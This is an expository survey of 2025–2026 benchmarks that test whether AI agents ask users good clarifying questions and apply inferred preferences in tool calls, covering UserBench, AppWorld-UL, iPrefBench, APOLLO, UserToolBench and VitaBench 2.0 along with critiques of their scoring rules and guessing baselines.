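The simulated customers in τ-bench often give away details before the agent asks, so τ-bench is a poor test of whether agents ask good questions. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes asking good questions the main test. Its simulated user opens with a vague travel request, holds back its preferences until the agent asks about them, and then only hints at them. Two benchmarks from 2026, AppWorld-UL and iPrefBench, extend the test to everyday apps and also count unnecessary questions.

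### How UserBench builds a trip

A trip has two to four parts, chosen from flight, hotel, apartment, rental car and restaurant. The researchers collected 82 preferences for these, such as a direct flight or a king-sized bed, and paired each with about eleven indirect ways of expressing it. Each has to imply the preference clearly without stating it. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say they keep a packed schedule and like routes that minimize transit time.

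A program then samples preferences and combines them into trips. In a "Travel-233" trip, one part has two preferences and the other two parts have three each. GPT-4o wrote the travel options under human supervision, and the search results for each part of a trip mix four kinds:

- one best option, which satisfies every preference at the lowest total cost;
- two correct options, which satisfy every preference but cost more;
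- ten wrong options, each of which violates at least one preference;
- five noise options, which are irrelevant or absurd, such as a 1,000-hour flight for $1 million.

The total cost includes any extras the preferences call for. If the user wants business class, the price of the upgrade counts.

The paper's text says the test set has 417 trips, but the three difficulty levels add up to 471 (118 + 201 + 152). The percentages also fit only 471. For instance, the paper gives the 187 trips that include a hotel as 39.7% of the total. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same team, also lists 471 test cases, so 417 is almost certainly a typing error.

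### One episode

In each of its 20 turns, the agent can search, message the user, or answer. A search returns options only if it matches the details of the trip. To imitate unreliable tools, the benchmark makes every fifth search fail. To answer, the agent gives the number of one option for one part of the trip.

GPT-4o plays the user. It first sorts each message from the agent into one of four types, which determines the reply:

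| The agent's message | The simulated user's reply |
|---|---|
| A concrete question about a preference the user has | A hint at that preference |
| A concrete question about something on which the user has no preference | A statement that it has none |
| A vague question, such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?" | A request to be more specific |
| Anything else | A short, neutral remark |

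If the agent goes three turns in a row without asking a question of the first type, the user brings up one of its remaining preferences at random. UserBench counts a preference as actively elicited if the user gave it in reply to the agent's question, and as passively elicited if the user volunteered it.

In one published episode, Claude Sonnet 4 plans a trip to New York for a user who has four preferences each for the flight, rental car and restaurant. It uses the first three turns to search. On the fourth, it asks four questions about the flight, and the user replies that a connection is fine if it means seeing another airport. On the fifth, it asks about airlines, checked bags and amenities, and the user objects that this is too vague. It then asks about one thing at a time: bags, airlines, and whether a shorter journey is worth a higher price. The user has no preference about bags, always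 feels well taken care of with United, and gets restless during long layovers. On the ninth turn, the model picks flight F15, the best option.

Three of the agent's five messages drew out a preference, so 60% of its questions were valid by UserBench's definition. It had learned three of the four flight preferences, or three of the twelve preferences for the whole trip.

The episode also shows two problems with the rules. First, GPT-4o accepted four questions in one message and then rejected three equally specific ones in the next, including the airline question that worked two turns later. Second, a message can draw out only one preference, however many questions it contains. An agent would need twelve successful messages to learn all twelve preferences, plus three searches and three answers, which would use 18 of its 20 turns. Low elicitation rates are therefore partly a product of the rules,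 since a real traveler asked about airlines, bags and meals would probably answer all three parts.

### Scoring an itinerary

For each part of the trip, the agent earns 1.0 for the best option, 0.8 for a correct one and 0 for anything else. The score for the trip is the average over its parts. Suppose an agent picks the best flight, a correct hotel that isn't the cheapest, and a restaurant that meets three of the user's four preferences. Its score is

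$$\frac{1.0 + 0.8 + 0}{3} = 0.6.$$

The restaurant earns nothing, even though it meets most of the preferences. AcCoRD's outcome score would give partial credit for it.

In the main setting the agent may give one answer for each part of the trip. In a second setting it may give several, and only the highest-scoring one counts. These are some of the 2025 results:

| Model | Score, one answer | Actively elicited | Score, several answers | Actively elicited |
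|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 24.1% | 0.710 | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 23.9% | 0.673 | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 | 26.3% | 0.612 | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 18.9% | 0.391 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.159 | 8.1% | 0.234 | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 11.2% | 0.311 | 11.7% |

When models were allowed only one answer, GPT-4o scored highest of the eleven and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowest. Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most preferences but came third, so it didn't use some of what it learned when choosing. Trips got harder mainly when a single part had many preferences. For the same total number of preferences, models did better when these were spread over more parts of the trip.

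### What guessing would score

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an agent would get by picking at random. The paper's table of statistics lists 1 best, 3 correct, 10 wrong and 5 noise options, which looks like 19. But the appendix explains that the three correct options include the best one, so there are 18. A random pick then scores on average

$$\frac{1 \times 1.0 + 2 \times 0.8}{18} \approx 0.14.$$

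An agent that skips the absurd noise options and picks at random from the other 13 scores 0.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below the earlier figure, and Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored between that figure and 0.20. DeepSeek-V3 and two larger Qwen3 models scored barely above 0.20, and only the top three models clearly beat it.

The weaker models probably weren't guessing at random, though. A random guesser would always find the options and pick one, whereas a real agent can run out of turns and score 0 for part of the trip. Qian and colleagues also cut the wrong options from ten to five. This would raise the guesser with common sense from 0.20 to 0.33, but Qwen3-32B rose only from 0.210 to 0.241 and Qwen3-14B fell slightly. Perhaps these models left parts of the trip unanswered, or chose the same tempting wrong options each time.

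Guessing pays much better when the agent may give several answers. Suppose it makes five different random picks from the 13 realistic options. The best option is among them 38% of the time, and at least one of the three correct options is among them 80% of the time. The expected score is

$$0.38 + 0.8 \times (0.80 - 0.38) \approx 0.72,$$

about the same as GPT-4o's 0.710. A trip with three parts leaves enough turns for this, since three searches and fifteen answers take 18, and the agent never has to ask the user anything.

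That doesn't prove GPT-4o worked this way, but its active elicitation fell by almost half while its score more than doubled. Qian and colleagues also conclude that the higher scores come more from covering many options than from understanding the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, elicited somewhat more preferences in this setting, so better understanding may explain a little of their gain.

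### Later scores on the same trips

UserRL reused the 471 trips with a new interface and a limit of 16 turns. GPT-4o scored 0.364 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.347. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.573 after reinforcement learning on similar tasks, so agents can learn to do much better on these trips.

More recently, *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) listed scores of 0.574 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.554 for GPT-4.1 and 0.596 for GPT-4o-mini, all taken from *InfoPO* (2026). The 4-billion-parameter model trained for *EAU* scored 0.615. But GPT-4o-mini had scored only 0.098 in UserRL. The model can hardly have improved sixfold, so most of the difference must come from the set-up. One known change is that GPT-4o-mini also played the user in the later tests, whereas GPT-4o had played it in the earlier ones. The rise from 0.33 to about 0.6 is therefore not good evidence that the models improved.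 None of these comparisons includes a leading model of late 2026.

Newer models still have trouble with travel planning. *Trip+* (2026), a separate benchmark in which needs and conditions change during the conversation, found that models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make mistakes in deciding whether to plan, ask a question, or report that the request is impossible.

### AppWorld-UL: three reasons to contact the user

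Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, test these decisions outside travel. They started from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with about 475 functions in total. AppWorld's own tasks have complete instructions. The researchers took 34 task templates and changed each by hand so that the agent would have to contact the user. Each change took about six hours to design and check, and there are three kinds:

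- Clarification. The user asks the agent to attach a workout-related note to an email, but there are two such notes.
- Infeasibility. The user asks the agent to forward an announcement to an address that doesn't exist. Once the agent reports this, the user supplies the right address.
- Confirmation. The user is buying things for a forgetful brother and tells the agent to check back if his payment doesn't match the total price. It doesn't match, and the user finds out that he left a paper shredder off his list.

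This produced 306 tasks. Another 210 combine two or three of these needs, for a total of 516. An earlier abstract of *AppWorld-UL* mentions only the first 306 tasks and a score of 38.2% for GPT-5, which is why both sets of figures are in use.

The simulated user has only the task and a short list of question-and-answer pairs. A language model checks whether the agent's message matches a pair on the list. If it does, the user gives the paired answer in natural wording. Otherwise, the user tells the agent to decide for itself or ask something else. Some pairs cover questions the agent shouldn't ask. In one task, the agent should confirm the purchase of a coffee maker only under a condition that never arises. If the agent asks anyway, the user says there was no need to ask.

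These limits seem to work. Chen and colleagues read 312 replies and found four mistakes. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 39.2% to 44.5% depending on which model simulated the user, a smaller range than the 15 points Jain and Sandhu found for τ-bench-style tasks.

Programs first check the final state of the apps, for example that the right note went to the right person and that nothing else changed. The main score also requires that the agent asked every necessary question on the list, so an agent that guesses correctly still fails. This requirement matters because agents can pass the state checks by guessing. In a test where the simulated user refused to answer anything, GPT-5.5 still passed these checks on 24.5% of the clarification tasks.

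Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 48.6% of all tasks. It solved 61.8% of the infeasible tasks, 60.8% of the confirmation tasks, 50.0% of the clarification tasks and 35.7% of the compositional tasks, which combine several needs. Its average on the three single-need types is 57.5%, so the compositional result is close to the 33% expected if each task combined two needs and the agent's success on one didn't affect its success on the other. In all these results, the agent wrote code to operate the apps. When the same model called functions one by one, it solved only 27.3%.

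The apps explain only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 solved 41.8% of the tasks in the normal setting and 78.1% when the prompt contained all the user's answers. The comparison is slightly unfair, because in the second case the agent doesn't have to ask anything and a lucky guess counts. But GPT-5.5 solved only 12.8% of tasks when the user refused to answer, so luck can't explain most of the 36-point gap.

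### Interaction recall and precision

Chen and colleagues also measure the questions themselves, in two ways:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{expected questions the agent asked}}{\text{all expected questions}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{expected questions the agent asked}}{\text{all questions it asked}}.$$

Suppose a user wants to exchange the shirt she bought last week for a larger size. She bought two shirts that week, and the larger size is out of stock, so the agent is expected to ask which shirt she means and what she wants instead. The agent asks which shirt, which delivery company she prefers and whether she needs a receipt, then orders a different shirt in the larger size. It asked one of the two expected questions, so its recall is 1/2. One of its three questions was expected, so its precision is 1/3. If it had asked ten questions, including both expected ones, its recall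 would be 1 and its precision 1/5.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 69.4% and a precision of 59.9%. It missed nearly a third of the expected questions even though it had instructions to ask whenever there were several ways to complete a task. Its recall was much higher on infeasible tasks (81.4%) than on clarification tasks (61.8%), and every other model tested showed a similar gap when it wrote code. This is probably because a failed email produces an error message that the agent can't easily overlook, whereas an agent that finds one workout note may never look for a second.

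Agents that ask for missing information can still fail the task. Claude's success on infeasible tasks was about 20 points lower than its recall. Some agents got a useful answer and then forgot a requirement from the original request, and others asked several questions at once and mixed up the replies.

Precision doesn't count toward the main score. Chen and colleagues explain that AppWorld tasks often have several valid solutions, so no list can include every reasonable question, and a precision penalty would punish some reasonable ones. But without the penalty, an agent can ask the user about everything and still get full marks if it then completes the task.

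### iPrefBench: questions the agent could have answered itself

Some questions are unnecessary because the agent already has the answer. A person who asks an assistant to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow expects it to know which restaurant that is. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is built around this distinction, with 130 tasks for one fictional user, Jordan Avery, on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agent receives a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done, from bank transfers to bike rides, and can also ask a simulated Jordan questions.

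Every missing detail in a task is either inferable, meaning the log supports a clear answer, or ask-only, meaning only the user knows it. In the restaurant request, the restaurant is inferable, while the time and the number of guests are ask-only. Reviewers checked each detail and, where possible, made the right answer for an ask-only detail differ from the app's default, so that an agent would rarely succeed by keeping the default. On average, a task has about two inferable details and just under one ask-only detail.

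An LLM judge scores each task against a rubric. Some items check that the agent carried out the action, such as making a reservation, and others check each choice that depends on Jordan. The agent succeeds only if it meets every item. The judge agreed with human raters on 95.7% of items.

Claude Opus 5 had the best results. It met 91.6% of the action items but only 69.4% of the items about Jordan's choices, and it fully succeeded on 47.7% of tasks. It got 76.3% of the choices right when it could infer them and 51.3% when it could learn them only by asking.

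iPrefBench measures recall and precision more strictly than AppWorld-UL. It splits a message into separate requests for information, and a request counts against precision if it repeats an earlier one or if the log already contained the answer. Claude Opus 5 asked for 44.2% of the ask-only details, with a precision of 65.8%. The other six models had a recall of between 10.6% and 25.7%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, at the bottom, sent about one message for every twelve tasks.

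The questions that agents did ask were almost always clear and easy to answer, so the main problem was that they often didn't ask. Ning and colleagues read the failed attempts of two models and found two ways this happens. In a silent default, the agent never notices a decision to make. For example, one agent booked a trip for "a few days coming up" on the dates the app had already filled in. In a silent guess, the agent notices the gap but fills it without asking. Another agent, booking a ride for Jordan and some friends, assumed a group of at most four and ordered a car with one seat too few. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning and then decided against it.

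Agents also guess correctly often enough to hide their failure to ask. Kimi K3 asked for only 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of the ask-only choices right. The two figures use slightly different averages, but that would hardly explain the whole difference. A benchmark that scored only the outcome would give the model credit for its correct guesses.

As in AppWorld-UL, agents were more likely to ask when something visibly went wrong, and they sent 2.3 times as many questions when Jordan's preferred option was unavailable. With more of the log, they inferred more preferences correctly and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but they didn't get better at noticing what they couldn't learn from it. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% with no log to 21.2% with the full one. The log can also mislead agents. One recorded a run as Jordan's usual morning workout, although Jordan had recently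 switched to cycling. VitaBench 2.0 tests agents on such changes over a series of tasks.

### What a question costs the user

The obvious remedy is to tell agents to ask more. Ning and colleagues added a step before each task in which the agent lists whatever it can't settle from the log and asks about it:

| Model | Extra step | Tasks solved | Recall | Precision | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
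| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

We can use these figures to estimate how much of Jordan's time the improvement took. With the extra step, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for nearly 70 more of the benchmark's roughly 115 ask-only details, made about 110 more unnecessary requests, and solved 19 more tasks. Jordan therefore gives nine or ten extra answers for each extra task solved, which takes about a minute and a half if each answer takes ten seconds. Most people would accept that to avoid a flight on the wrong dates, but perhaps not to get the right seat at a restaurant.

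Whether a particular question is worth asking depends on how likely the agent is to guess right and how much a mistake would cost. If its best guess is right with probability $p$, a wrong guess costs the user $L$, and answering costs the user $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

$$(1 - p)L > c.$$

Suppose answering a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time and attention. If she has taken an aisle seat on nine flights out of ten and would pay $5 to avoid the wrong seat, guessing costs her 50 cents on average, so the agent should book the aisle. If the app's default dates are right one time in ten and changing the ticket costs $200, guessing costs her $180 on average, so the agent should ask.

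None of the three benchmarks scores agents this way. In UserBench, a question uses one of the agent's turns but places no burden on the user. Qian and colleagues rarely saw agents ask too much, but they suggest reducing rewards the longer an agent takes to answer and penalizing correct answers it reached without asking. AppWorld-UL reports precision but leaves it out of the score. iPrefBench comes closest, but it gives every unnecessary request the same weight. An agent that checks Jordan's usual seat before charging $2,000 to a card loses as much precision as one that checks the usual coffee order.

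Questions also burden some people more than others. The nervous traveler who wants to approve every detail would welcome many of the requests that iPrefBench counts as unnecessary, while someone in a meeting might resent even a necessary one. iPrefBench has only one user, Jordan, so its results can't show whether an agent would ask these two people different numbers of questions.

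## APOLLO and UserToolBench: applying past preferences in tool calls

In iPrefBench, a question counts against the agent if the user's log already contained the answer. Several other benchmarks focus on what an agent can learn from such a record. They give the agent a user's earlier conversations and a new request that leaves something out. The agent has to infer what the user prefers and act on it, either by choosing one tool over another or by filling in a tool's parameters (the values passed to a function, such as a date or a seat type). The two main benchmarks of this kind are APOLLO (July 2026) and UserToolBench (August 2026). They deal mostly with outcome preferences, while PrefIx covers preferences about how the agent works.

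### From past seats to a booking

Suppose a traveler asks an agent to book him on the 9:15 flight to Denver on Tuesday. The agent's record of him includes three earlier trips. In March and again in June, he chose an aisle seat over a window seat. In August only middle seats were left, and he complained afterwards about sitting between two strangers. The rest of the record is about restaurants, films and his bank.

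The agent first has to notice that the request doesn't mention a seat, although the booking function has a parameter for one. It then has to find the three relevant conversations, conclude that he prefers the aisle, and make a call such as

`book_flight(flight="DN915", date="Tuesday", seat="aisle")`

If the function takes a seat number instead, the agent must first call another function to get the seat map, then pick a free aisle seat. A mistake at any of these steps can put him in the wrong seat, so a wrong booking alone doesn't show which step failed.

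### Two designs from 2025

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced PEToolBench in *PEToolLLM*. It mainly tests which tool an agent chooses. They sorted 7,454 tools into groups of tools that do the same job and gave each simulated user one preferred tool per group. Each user's preferred tools share attributes, such as the other services they work with. For example, if a user's history includes Google Scholar, the agent should choose Google Search over other search engines. The correct tool never appears in the user's history, so the agent can't just repeat an earlier choice.

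GPT-4o picked the right tool 53.7% of the time when the history contained only preferred tools. Accuracy fell to 45.7% when the history also contained disliked tools, labeled as such, and to 33.6% when the only clue was that recent choices counted for more than old ones. In that last condition, the untrained models did worse than with no history. They set the parameters correctly much more often than they picked the right tool (79.7% overall for GPT-4o), which is unsurprising because the tools in a group take the same parameters.

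*ToolSpectrum* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a written profile of the user, a description of the circumstances (the weather or a slow connection, for example), or both, so the agent doesn't need to infer anything from past behavior. It reports separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the choice of app, the choice of function, the required parameters and the optional parameters.

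Given only a profile, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on apps and 0.52 on optional parameters, which hold most of the personal details. Given both a profile and circumstances, it scored 0.32 on apps. Some of those requests break an app's rules, so the agent should make no call, but GPT-4o often made one anyway. The answer key is a weakness because GPT-4o wrote the reference calls, did the first quality check on them, and was then one of the models tested against them.

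### How APOLLO builds a history

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Preference Following in Tool Calling Language Agents*, created APOLLO with 20 fictional users and 15 tools for commuting, travel, entertainment and food. They wrote some example preferences by hand, had GPT-4.1 generate the rest, and checked that a tool call could express each one. GPT-4.1 then wrote a conversation that reveals a preference and a later request that doesn't mention it. Reviewers corrected both. The team placed the conversation at a random position among unrelated ones, making a history of 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. The process produced 2,192 pairs of conversation and request.

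An explicit preference is one the user states, for instance that she always pays for flights by credit card. An implicit preference is one she reveals through what she chooses, complains about or compares. In one conversation, the agent offers a choice of drinks and the user says that tea makes her sleepy, juice isn't enough for a long coding session, and coffee usually keeps her on track. The distinction comes from a chat benchmark that Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) presented in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*.

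The requests are also either reactive or proactive. A reactive request asks for something directly, such as a flight to Orlando tomorrow. A proactive request only describes a situation, such as a calendar reminder to arrange the flight, and the agent has to work out what to do.

For each pair, the researchers either wrote the correct calls by hand or extracted their parameters from the history. An agent gets an accuracy of 1 if its whole sequence of calls matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A second measure, F1, gives partial credit for each matching call.

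### What APOLLO found

These are the accuracies, in percent, averaged over four history lengths:

| Model | All | Explicit | Implicit | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 76.7 | 31.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 44.2 | 63.1 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 47.5 | 24.9 | 39.3 | 30.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.0 | 50.4 | 19.7 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.7 | 43.5 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 29.8 |

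GPT-4o did best overall. How the user revealed the preference affected scores far more than the form of the request did. GPT-4o's score fell 45 points when the preference was implicit, but only 9 when the request was proactive. None of the tested models was recent when the paper appeared, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

Longer histories made the task harder. GPT-4o's score fell from 56.8% at 2,000 tokens to 48.3% at 12,000, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 51.2% to 18.2%. Chen, Lu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning helps, but its effect varied by model. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's average score by about 10 points, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did slightly worse with reasoning (30.6%) than without it (31.7%).

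The researchers also read 50 of GPT-4o's failed attempts. In 48% it made up a preference, and in 34% it overlooked the real one or asked the user for it. Only 8% failed because of mistakes unrelated to preferences, such as a wrong date. The instructions told agents not to ask questions, so an agent unsure what the user wanted had no acceptable way to find out.

Reminding Qwen3-8B to consider past preferences raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points on average. Reinforcement learning helped much more, raising the reasoning version's accuracy from 44.4% to 74.2% on 4,000-token histories from five users it hadn't seen in training. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations for both the training and test users, so the model may partly have learned how GPT-4.1 tends to hint at preferences.

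### UserToolBench and the hidden profile

*UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on records of real people using an assistant. A language model turned these into profiles with identifying details removed, and the researchers kept 10 of 100 candidates. Each profile covers things like budget habits, travel style and how the person talks to a chatbot. But language models wrote the conversations, with one playing the user and another planning the correct tool calls, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 1,065 turns on 300 topics and uses 170 tools.

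Both of these models could see the profile, but the agent being tested can't. If $p$ is the profile, $h$ the history, $q$ the current request and $T$ the available tools, the reference calls $y^*$ and the agent's calls $\hat{y}$ are

$$y^* = f_{\text{ref}}(p, h, q, T), \qquad \hat{y} = f_{\theta}(h, q, T).$$

For example, a user asks for a hotel near the airport without mentioning a budget. The reference call includes the usual budget from his profile, and the agent has to find it in the history of earlier conversations. The test is fair only if that history reveals the budget. Yin and colleagues checked values like this against both the profile and the history, but they don't report how often a careful reader could recover them from the history alone.

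The 799 scored tasks divide about evenly into those that need one tool, those that need several, and those that lack information. In the last group, the agent should fill in the missing detail if it can be inferred from the history and ask the user otherwise. This is a clear improvement on APOLLO, where asking the user is never the correct response.

There are two scores. Exact accuracy requires the right tools, in the right order, with the required parameters that matter to the decision. Relaxed accuracy also accepts other sequences of valid calls that complete the explicit request and respect any constraint the history makes unambiguous. These are the results for the six general-purpose models, in percent:

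| Model | One tool, exact | Several tools, exact | Missing information, exact | Overall, exact | Overall, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 49.4 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 42.5 | 72.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.3 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 58.0 | 33.5 | 19.5 | 37.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 34.3 | 64.0 |
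| GPT-5.4 | 40.2 | 13.5 | 42.2 | 32.0 | 67.7 |

Every model did much worse on tasks with several tools than on tasks with one. GPT-5.4 had the worst score on tasks with several tools but the best on tasks with missing information, so deciding when to ask seems to be a different skill from planning a sequence of calls. Some models also did worse later in a user's history. GPT-5.4 fell from 52.1% in the first third to 31.3% in the last, while Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 30.4% to 45.2%. These figures should be read with some caution because GPT-5.4's average over the three thirds is 41.5%, well above its overall score of 32.0%.

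### How much of the gap is about preferences

Yin and colleagues interpret the difference between the two scores as evidence that agents complete tasks without serving the particular user. Their own analysis of failures only partly supports this. They labeled the failed attempts of seven models, and each attempt could have several labels. Between 82% and 97% of the attempts had calls in the wrong order or failed to pass information from one call to the next, and 41% to 54% violated a constraint that the user had stated or that the history established. Only 5% to 17% were labeled as missing an implicit preference.

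The researchers explain that when an agent misses a preference, it often calls the wrong tool or omits a call, and these errors have their own labels. That is plausible, but ordinary planning mistakes get the same labels.

In Yin and colleagues' main example, a shop owner wants the author and publication date of a news article discussed earlier but hasn't saved the link. The reference solution searches for the article and then looks up its details. A GPT model skipped the search and made up a web address. Yin and colleagues present this as a failure to respect her preference for well-grounded evidence. But anyone who asks about an article wants the details of the real one, so this agent would also fail a test with no personalization.

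The audit also found far more major deviations (29% to 66%, depending on the model) than slight ones (at most 2.1%). But it counts a substantially different sequence of tools as major whether or not the user would mind. The results therefore show that agents often differ greatly from the reference, but not how often the user would be worse off.

### Three correct parameters out of four

A strict score also doesn't show how close an agent came. Suppose the traveler's history shows that he wants an aisle seat, flies economy, pays by credit card and buys insurance, and the agent gets the first three right but leaves out the insurance. As with AcCoRD's two outcome scores, the average over the parameters is 0.75, while the all-or-nothing score is 0.

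APOLLO's accuracy is all-or-nothing, but its F1 gives partial credit. If the correct solution is a search followed by a booking and the agent got only the search right, its F1 would be 0.5, because a booking that matches only in part earns no credit.

The benchmark in *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, August 2026) has 6,962 tasks, of which 2,280 end in a tool call and the rest in a text such as a diet plan. In the tool tasks, it scores only the parameters that should reflect the user's preferences, each one separately, and averages the scores.

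The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference. If an agent gets each of four parameters right 80% of the time, independently, it scores 0.80 when the parameters are averaged and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ when all four must be right. Random guessing also scores higher under the average. With three options per parameter, it averages 0.33 but gets all four right only once in 81 attempts. An agent that scores 60% on average parameters and one that scores 40% on exact calls could therefore have similar ability, or the second could be much better.

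Parameter-level scoring is more useful to a developer, who can see that the agent handles seats well but forgets insurance. The strict score is closer to what the traveler cares about if any mistake means he has to call the airline. Neither score reflects that missing insurance may cost him much more than the wrong seat. A benchmark can report both scores with little extra work because they use the same comparisons.

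### Scoring with a judge

ETAPP, a 2025 benchmark of 800 cases, allows the agent more freedom in how it responds. For each case, people wrote key points that a good response should take into account, and an LLM judge uses them to score the agent's work. For the Denver flight, a key point might be that the traveler should get an aisle seat, and the judge could then accept either 14C or 22D. As Chen, Lu and colleagues point out, ETAPP supplies the preferences to the model, so it tests how well the agent uses preferences more than how well it discovers them.

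Using a judge makes the score depend less on one reference call, but more on the judge. Song and colleagues had three models judge the same outputs, and GPT-5.1 scored 59.8% with the strictest judge and 76.7% with the most lenient. The judges disagreed much more about text than about tool calls. GPT-5.1's score ranged from 58.4% to 84.6% in writing and design, where every task ends in a text, and from 76.2% to 83.2% in daily consumption, where every task ends in a tool call. ETAPP's key points address the same weakness by giving the judge something specific to look for.

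Even for a tool call, a judge can be generous. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a user wants food delivered. He usually likes spicy food but has a cold, prefers Western cuisine and spends 20 to 30 yuan. The agent ordered something mild and Western for "under 30" and got full marks, although that would also allow a 10-yuan meal. It also excluded seafood, which none of the three scored requirements called for, and this didn't affect the score. An exact comparison with a reference order would probably have rejected the price range, and perhaps the seafood restriction too. (The cold is an example of a preference that changes, which VitaBench 2.0 tests in more depth.)

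### Does a history determine one correct call?

All of these scores except ToolSpectrum's and ETAPP's depend on the assumption that a good agent can infer what to do from the user's history, which is often false for real people.

The traveler took the aisle seat twice. Suppose the window seat cost $30 more both times. His choices then show only that he wouldn't pay $30 extra for a window. On the Denver flight, neither seat costs extra, so he would rather have the window if he would pay anything at all to have it instead of an aisle. Someone who would pay $20 extra for a window would have made the same choices and the same complaint about the middle seat, and would be annoyed to get an aisle on the Denver flight.

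In one APOLLO conversation with this structure, a user says that IMAX is fun sometimes but that he doesn't want to spend money on the type of hall, so the agent books a standard one. If a later showing cost the same in both halls, IMAX might be the better choice, although "standard" is the obvious value to copy from the history.

APOLLO guards against misreading mainly by choosing the preference first and then writing the history to fit it. Reviewers checked that each conversation reflects the preference, and no other conversation in the main test contradicts it. As a result, though, the evidence for a preference comes from one conversation, and sometimes from one choice. A user who once paid by credit card may have done so only because it suited her that day. GPT-4o's 31.6% on implicit preferences probably includes some cases where the history is ambiguous. Chen, Lu and colleagues don't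 report how well people do on the same task, which would help to show how many such cases there are.

PEToolBench similarly settles the question by design, since each user has exactly one preferred tool per group. Song and colleagues base 56% of their tasks on at least two relevant pieces of evidence. They also had two people check whether 200 tasks were reasonable, coherent and consistent with the persona. The two agreed on 80.2% of the labels, and the researchers revised about 10% of all tasks. These checks catch contradictions, but a coherent history can still fit two different preferences.

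Ambiguity can't explain all the failures, though. Song and colleagues found that models did better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at acting on them. If a model can state a preference when asked, the history was clear enough, and the model failed to apply it. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tests a harder way of applying preferences. In 29.3% of its cases, the agent must apply an unstated preference to a parameter that never appeared in the history, much as one might infer from someone's choice of cheap hotels that they would want the cheaper fare.

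The other difficulty is that several calls may suit the user equally well. If aisle seats 14C and 22D are both free, a scorer that expects 14C fails half of the agents that choose between them at random. Parameters with a few broad values, such as "aisle", largely avoid this problem. Song and colleagues also avoid some of it by leaving out parameters unrelated to the user's preferences.

Yin and colleagues are the most open about the problem. They write that most of their tasks have a single reference solution, so exact matching can penalize an alternative the user would accept, and that future versions should score against sets of valid solutions. Their relaxed score is a partial remedy, and it changes the rankings. Moving from exact to relaxed accuracy raises GPT-5.4 from last to third among the six general-purpose models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro overtakes GLM-5 for first place.

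Researchers could check this more directly by showing real users the calls that a benchmark rejects and asking which they would have accepted. UserToolBench would be a natural first benchmark to test this way, but the people behind its profiles are anonymous, so researchers would have to recruit new users willing to share their histories and judge what an agent does with them.

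## VitaBench 2.0: preferences that change over a series of tasks

In APOLLO's main test, nothing in a user's history contradicts the preference the agent needs. But people change their habits, and an agent that keeps following the old ones serves them less well over time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the *VitaBench 2.0* benchmark around such changes. Several of them work at Meituan, a Chinese company that delivers food and sells travel and local services, and the tasks cover similar services.

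### Users, histories and tasks

VitaBench 2.0 has 56 fictional users with a total of 2,286 preferences, or about 41 each. People wrote the users' profiles and preferences. Each user makes a fixed sequence of 10 to 20 requests, such as to order a meal or buy a train ticket, for 819 tasks in total. The agent has 66 tools for delivery, in-store services and travel.

Before each task, the agent receives new records of what the user has done since the previous task, but not the list of the user's preferences. The records include conversations with an assistant and logs of searches, orders and reviews. A language model wrote them around clues that people had designed, and people reviewed the result. An average user's records span more than four years and contain 2,093 events, only 221 of them purchases. About a fifth of the events are noise, such as idle browsing, short-lived interests and orders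 placed for somebody else.

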